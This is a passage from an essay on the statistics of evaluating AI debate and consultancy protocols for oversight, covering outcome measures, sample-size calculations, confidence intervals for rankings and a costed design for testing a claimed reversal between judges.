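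Equal gains in accuracy can look different under another outcome measure. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate raised accuracy by 28 points over direct answering for both AI judges (48% to 76%) and human judges (60% to 88%). If an expert would score 93%, the AI judges recovered 62% of the gap between direct answering and expert accuracy, and the human judges recovered 85%.

The larger problem is a small denominator. Here are two invented tasks with 128 questions each:

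| Task | Unaided | Debate | Expert | Gap recovered | If the expert gets three more or three fewer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 50% | 75% | 90% | 63% | 59% or 66% |
| Small gap | 80% | 82% | 84% | 50% | 32% or 121% |

On the small-gap task, the 4-point denominator has a standard error of about 4.8 points if the accuracies come from separate samples. The expert would then score below the unaided judge by chance about 20% of the time, which makes the denominator negative and reverses the ranking of protocols. When a gap of zero is consistent with the data, a correct 95% interval for the ratio has no upper or lower limit. If the judge is a copy of the debaters and has the same information, the true gap is zero and the measure is undefined.

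On any one task with a positive gap, the share of the gap recovered ranks protocols exactly as accuracy does, because it subtracts the same baseline from each protocol's accuracy and divides by the same gap. But averaging over tasks can reverse the ranking. Suppose debate gains 20 points on the large-gap task and loses 2 on the small-gap task, while consultancy gains 10 and 0. Debate's average gain is 9 points and consultancy's is 5. But debate recovers 50% and −50% of the two gaps, an average of zero, while consultancy recovers 25% and 0%, an average of 12.5%. The reversal is due to debate's 2-point loss on the small-gap task, which amounts to two or three questions.

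Researchers can prevent this by dividing the total gain by the total gap. Debate then recovers 41% of the gap (18/44) and consultancy 23% (10/44).

### The 2025 benchmark

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how often current AIs choose the right answer. They run each question twice, with the AI arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Let *p* be the probability that the judge gives the right answer in the first run, and *q* the probability that it gives the wrong answer in the second. The agent score difference is

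log *p* − log *q*.

If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge that believes everything scores zero, but it would have been over 90% accurate in the team's tests, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer over 90% of the time when free to choose.

This measure would probably rank open consultancy near the bottom, because Kenton and colleagues' judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. But open consultancy has higher overall accuracy than open debate on tasks with a hidden text.

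The published results use Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values. The printed formula simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*), which can rank protocols differently from the logarithmic version. A protocol with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.6 scores higher than one with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2 on the Brier version (0.4 against 0.2) but lower on the logarithmic version (0.29 against 0.41).

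The Brier version also resembles the older approach. When the AI argues for each answer half the time, the judge's average probability for the correct answer is ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2, so the new measure gives the same ranking as that average. Plain accuracy could still give a different ranking because it ignores how confident the judge is.

The experiment used 100 grade-school math questions from the GSM8K dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong answers, and some of the debaters and consultants had a calculator that the judge lacked.

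| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 | −0.24 | none |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | −0.34 | 12.1 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 | −7.2 to 6.8 |

The expected judge score measures how accurate the judge is if the AI tends to argue for whichever answer earns it a higher score. The slope measures how quickly the agent score difference rises as the AI becomes more persuasive. The four groups are in the same order in both score columns, but a single unopposed argument ranks far ahead of debate on slope.

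Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that debate "significantly outperforms" the alternatives, but their table gives no confidence intervals. When the scores are converted to the judge's average probability for the correct answer, the four debate protocols average about 85%, direct answering 81% and the best consultancy 59%. On 100 questions, the margin for a paired difference is about ±10 points if the judge gives all-or-nothing answers and the protocols disagree on a quarter of the questions. Averaging over five AI setups would narrow this somewhat. Debate's 26-point lead over consultancy is reliable for this judge and dataset, but its 4-point lead over direct answering isn't. The slopes come from at most five AI setups each, and small changes to consultancy move the slope from −7 to +7, so the slopes provide very little evidence.

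### Fixing the measure in advance

Chance alone will sometimes make several reasonable measures produce different rankings. Suppose debate's true lead is one standard error on each of two measures, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Debate will come out ahead on one measure and behind on the other about 12% of the time. In those cases, a researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can report either ranking.

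Carro and colleagues' human experiments show how much the choice of outcome measure can matter. Accuracy rose 16 points to 57.6% when people answered the same question before and after a debate. When the later question was about a related claim on the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% (p = 1.0). Final accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, but the gain was about twice as large in the first. Carro and colleagues say that debate's benefit transfers to related claims, but a p-value of 1.0 doesn't establish this.

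A dated plan can prevent this kind of choice if it specifies one main measure, the baseline, which questions count, and the rule for combining tasks. For open-role protocols, it should also specify how the experimenters will determine the AI's choice and handle disputed answer keys. Other measures can still appear as secondary results.

Studies of open-role protocols should also report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong choices, with the number of questions in each group. A developer can then weight the two accuracies by its own model's error rate, which will rarely match the error rate in the experiment.

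## Sample sizes for reliable rankings

Once researchers have fixed the measure and the main comparison, they can calculate the required number of questions before running anything. They usually need several times as many as the published experiments used.

### Comparing two protocols

If the discordance rate is *d* and debate's true advantage over direct answering is *δ*, the paired scores of +1, 0 and −1 have mean *δ* and variance *d* − *δ*², because their squares average *d*. With *n* questions, the standard error of debate's observed advantage is √[(*d* − *δ*²) / *n*].

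For significance at the 5% level, the observed advantage has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. Chance pulls it more than 0.84 standard errors below the true advantage only 20% of the time. The study therefore has 80% power if the true advantage is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ (*z*ₐ + *z*ₚ)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²,

where *z*ₐ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and *z*ₚ is 0.84 for 80% power. Kotawala checked this formula on real test results for three pairs of language models. In repeated samples of the prescribed size, the test detected the difference 80% to 83% of the time.

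| Discordance rate | 10-point advantage | 5-point advantage | 3-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 110 | 460 | 1,300 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 620 | 1,740 |
| 0.30 | 230 | 930 | 2,600 |
| 0.40 | 310 | 1,250 | 3,480 |
| Separate questions for each protocol | 290 each | 1,170 each | 3,270 each |

The last row assumes accuracies near 75%. To detect a 5-point advantage, an unpaired study needs about 2,340 different questions in total, while a paired study with a discordance rate of 0.30 needs 930.

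At that discordance rate, a single task with 128 questions can reliably detect only advantages of about 13 points or more. Pooling the 640 questions from Kenton and colleagues' five text-only tasks without a hidden source lowers that threshold to about 6 points.

The required number of questions is almost proportional to *d*. At 75% accuracy, two protocols whose errors were unrelated would disagree on about 38% of questions (*d* = 0.38). Kotawala's median saving from pairing implies a correlation of about 0.53 between two models' answers, which would put *d* near 0.18 and the number of questions needed to detect a 5-point difference near 550. Those models answered directly, though. A debate gives the judge a lot of new text that could change its answer in either direction, so the only good way to estimate *d* is to run a pilot study.

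The right *δ* to plan for is the smallest advantage that would change a developer's choice. Using an earlier study's estimate instead is risky because significant estimates from small studies are usually too large. Even if the estimate is accurate, a study whose result only just reaches significance has about half the questions it would need for 80% power. Confirming debate's advantage with GPT-3.5 as judge would take about 1,200 questions if the true advantage were exactly the 4 points observed, and nearly 5,000 if it were 2 points.

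Sample-size calculators can also be misused for paired studies. Kotawala describes a shortcut that multiplies the number from a calculator for unpaired studies by one minus the correlation. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions with three of five common tools, when the right answer is 1,028. The tools correctly report a figure for one group, but the shortcut ignores the variance of the other. The quick formula in *evalci* is also for unpaired proportions, so a paired design needs its simulation option.

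### Corrections and reversals

All of these extensions assume a discordance rate of 0.30 and 80% power:

| What the study has to show | Questions |
|---|---|
| One 5-point advantage | 930 |
| The same, corrected for 4 tests | 1,330 |
| The same, corrected for 39 tests | 1,960 |
| +5 points on one task and −5 on another, each significant | 1,230 per task |
| An interaction of 5 points between two tasks | 1,900 per task |

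The corrected figures use Bonferroni, which raises *z*ₐ from 1.96 to 3.22 for 39 tests.

A reversal is harder to establish than a single difference because it requires detecting two differences in opposite directions. If the two results are independent, an 80% chance of detecting both differences requires about an 89% chance of detecting each, which raises *z*ₚ from 0.84 to 1.25. The change-of-sign test requires slightly weaker evidence for each difference than two ordinary tests do, so it needs about 1,000 questions per task.

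With advantages of +5 and −5, the interaction is 10 points, which takes only about 470 questions per task to detect. A study of that size would usually show that the tasks differ, but it would confirm the reversal only 40% of the time. The number of questions needed to confirm a reversal depends mostly on the advantage closer to zero. If the advantages were +5 and −3, the change-of-sign test would need about 2,100 questions per task.

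### When several people judge each question

Collecting several judgments per question reduces the number of questions needed, up to a point. This table is for a 5-point advantage with accuracies near 75%. It uses the design effect with *ρ* = 0.3 (the correlation between two judgments of the same question) and *r* = 0.5 (the extent to which the same questions are hard under both protocols).

| Judgments per question and protocol | Questions | Total judgments |
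|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 590 | 2,350 |
| 5 | 340 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 260 | 5,200 |
| Unlimited | 180 | – |

Using two judgments per question instead of one seems worthwhile, since it requires 41% fewer questions and only 17% more judging. Beyond five judgments per question, adding more reduces the number of questions needed very little.

Miller gives a similar example for language models. With 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The calculation seems to contain a slip. With the stated correlation of 0.5, the variance between questions should be 1/12, not 1/9, which makes the figures 12.9 and 6.8.)

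Some researchers plan how many times to repeat each task but not how many tasks to use. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on how feedback helps models edit code, ran each of 36 tasks 13 times. The design effect was between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and outcome, so in the worst case the 468 paired runs were worth about 38 independent ones. The original power calculation treated the pairs as independent, and nobody calculated how many tasks the study needed. The smallest reliably detectable change in correctness was between 3 and 21 points, depending on the model.

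### Ranking more than two protocols

Four protocols make six pairs, and a full ranking is right only if every pair is in the right order. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, show how to put a confidence interval on each rank:

1. Compute an interval for every pairwise difference, wide enough that all of them contain their true values at once 95% of the time.
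2. For each protocol, count how many others are clearly better, meaning that the whole interval for the difference favors the other protocol. Count how many are clearly worse in the same way.
3. The protocol's best possible rank is one plus the number that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of protocols minus the number that are clearly worse.

In a hypothetical comparison of four protocols on 640 questions, every pair of protocols disagrees on 30% of the questions. Comparing all six pairs at once raises the multiplier for the confidence intervals from 1.96 to about 2.57, so two protocols must differ by about 5.6 percentage points for their order to be clear.

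| Protocol | Accuracy | Observed rank | 95% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 79% | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Direct answering | 75% | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Open consultancy | 72% | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Consultancy | 65% | 4 | 4 |

A developer could safely reject ordinary consultancy here, but couldn't say whether debate beats direct answering. If the four protocols were truly spaced 5 points apart, they would need about 1,950 questions for an 80% chance of getting the complete order with this confidence, twice as many as they would need to compare two protocols.

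The software package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) computes these intervals. It finds the multiplier by simulating random errors with the same correlations as the data and recording the largest standardized difference in each simulation. It therefore works when all the protocols answer the same questions, as long as the analyst supplies the correlations.

Resampling questions is fine for estimating the differences between protocols, but it isn't safe to judge ranks by counting how often each protocol comes first in the resamples. Mogstad and colleagues show that the bootstrap can fail to give valid intervals for ranks when there are more than two candidates, and it does badly when some of them are close. A protocol that came first by luck tends to stay near the top in the resamples, which makes its rank look more certain than it is.

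Rankings become less reliable as more candidates are added. When Mogstad and colleagues ranked American regions by how well poor children do later in life, the ranking of the 50 largest regions was fairly informative, but in the national ranking they could rarely tell whether a given region was high or low. They also found that the "high-mobility" neighborhoods that families were helped to move to in a Seattle experiment weren't statistically better than the rest. A developer who tries a dozen variants of debate and adopts the winner could easily make the same mistake.

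### Where the questions come from

For some tasks, the small samples were a choice, because more questions were available than the experiments used. Kenton and colleagues took 128 of the 8,500 questions in GSM8K and 128 from a set of 2,035 questions with images. Their logic task is synthetic, so a program can generate as many questions as needed.

Other tasks have few questions available. GPQA has a few hundred, and at a discordance rate of 0.30, the smallest advantage a study with 400 questions can reliably detect is about 7.6 points. Khan and colleagues had just 200 usable questions for human judges, because people remember a story after reading a debate about it. They also kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time, but fewer than half of the readers with limited time, had answered correctly. Looser filters would supply more questions, but also more ambiguous ones. With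 five judgments per question under each protocol and the correlations above, the smallest advantage a study with 200 questions can reliably detect is about 6.5 points. Unlimited judgments per question would lower that only to 4.7 points.

People's time also limits sample size. Human debates in the 2023 experiment took roughly two person-hours each. At that rate, the design above, with 340 questions and five judgments each, would need 3,400 person-hours for its 1,700 debates, not counting consultancies. Using AI debaters takes much less human time. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments in a little over a thousand hours, or about nine minutes each, so all 3,400 debate and consultancy judgments in that design would take at least 525 hours.

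When the judges are also AI models, each question costs little to run, and the price is falling quickly. Researchers can then afford to run 3,000 questions instead of 128, but the low price doesn't give them more questions with trustworthy answers or more datasets. Models can write new questions, but someone has to verify the answers, which is hardest for the questions where oversight matters most.

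### Which remedies help most

Adding datasets helps most for any claim about a kind of task. If debate's advantage varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over five datasets has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however many questions each dataset has. With twenty datasets, this minimum falls to 1.1 points. Using several sets of prompts similarly reduces the error from variation in wording.

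Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data, reduces the number of questions a study needs. A one-page plan that names one main comparison more than halves that number, because readers no longer have to correct for 39 possible comparisons.

Sequential stopping rules let researchers end a study early if the advantage turns out to be large. Checking the p-value five times and stopping when it drops below 5% isn't valid, because it raises the false positive rate to about 14%. A rule that allows checks at any time is valid but requires more questions, 2.15 times as many in Kotawala's largest example. For one pair of models that needed 2,362 questions with a fixed sample, simulated studies under such a rule stopped anywhere from about 1,000 to 5,000. A few planned checks with very strict early thresholds usually raise the maximum number of questions by only a few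 percent, so they are the better choice for an experiment with a fixed budget. Early stopping matters most with human judges, because each question is expensive.

Pooling released judgments takes little effort, but it adds little evidence about reversals. Combining the human results of Michael and colleagues with those from Khan and colleagues' test phase puts debate about 10 points ahead of consultancy, with a margin of about ±6. Both experiments used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, so the combined figure doesn't cover any new kind of task. The released data may be more useful for planning, because researchers could use them to estimate *ρ* and *r* instead of guessing. A pilot or subset used for these estimates should contain whole stories, as Miller recommends, so that it captures the correlation within each story.

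### A design for one claimed reversal

In Kenton and colleagues' tasks without a hidden text, the ranking of protocols may reverse between judges. Debate seemed to help a mid-strength judge but hurt the weakest one. This contrast is the part of the possible reversal most relevant to oversight, because if it's real, a developer needs to know how weak a judge can be before debate starts to do harm.

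Suppose debate's true advantage is 5 points with the mid-strength judge and −5 points with the weak one. The standard deviation of this advantage is 5 points between datasets and 3 points between sets of prompts, and *d* is 0.30. The researchers can use at most 3,000 questions, and they write a separate set of prompts for each dataset. They treat debate's average advantage on each dataset as a single observation, which accounts for variation across datasets, prompts and questions.

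| Datasets | Questions in each | Chance of confirming the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 20% |
| 10 | 300 | 50% |
| 20 | 150 | 80% |
| 40 | 75 | 95% |

These figures treat the two judges' errors as independent. The judges read the same debates, so the chances with five or ten datasets are probably lower.

Forty suitable datasets may be hard to find, so take twenty. The experiment would run like this:

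1. Run a pilot on 200 questions from other datasets. Use it to choose the prompts, with equal effort for debate and direct answering, and to estimate *d*. The margin on *d* would be about ±6 points, which changes the required number of questions by about a fifth.
2. Pick the two judges by their accuracy when answering directly, without looking at how they do with debates.
3. Publish a plan that names one change-of-sign test for these two judges.
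4. Generate one debate per question. Have both judges read it, and have them answer directly in a separate run, with the same random answer order throughout.
5. Have people check the marked answer wherever either judge was right under exactly one protocol. They shouldn't see which protocol gave which answer.

Step 5 saves a lot of work. If both protocols led a judge to the same answer, the question adds nothing to the difference between the protocols for that judge, even if the marked answer is wrong. If *d* is 0.30 for each judge, people have to check at most 1,800 of the 3,000 questions.

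A three-round debate takes six arguments, and the two judges add four answers, so the main experiment needs 30,000 model calls. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million. If each question uses 14,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 3,000 of output, at illustrative prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens, the total is about $435. It rises to about $2,500 if the debaters write ten times as much private reasoning. Picking the best of four candidate arguments each time would roughly quadruple the $435, and Kenton and colleagues saw no substantial loss of accuracy without this step.

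Checking answers would cost far more. At five minutes each, 1,800 checks would take 150 hours and cost $7,500 at $50 an hour, and graduate-level science questions would take longer. Finding twenty datasets and writing the prompts would probably take a researcher several weeks. Replacing the mid-strength judge with people would add at least 460 hours for the debates alone, at Khan and colleagues' rate. Using human debaters as well would bring the debates to about 6,000 person-hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person.
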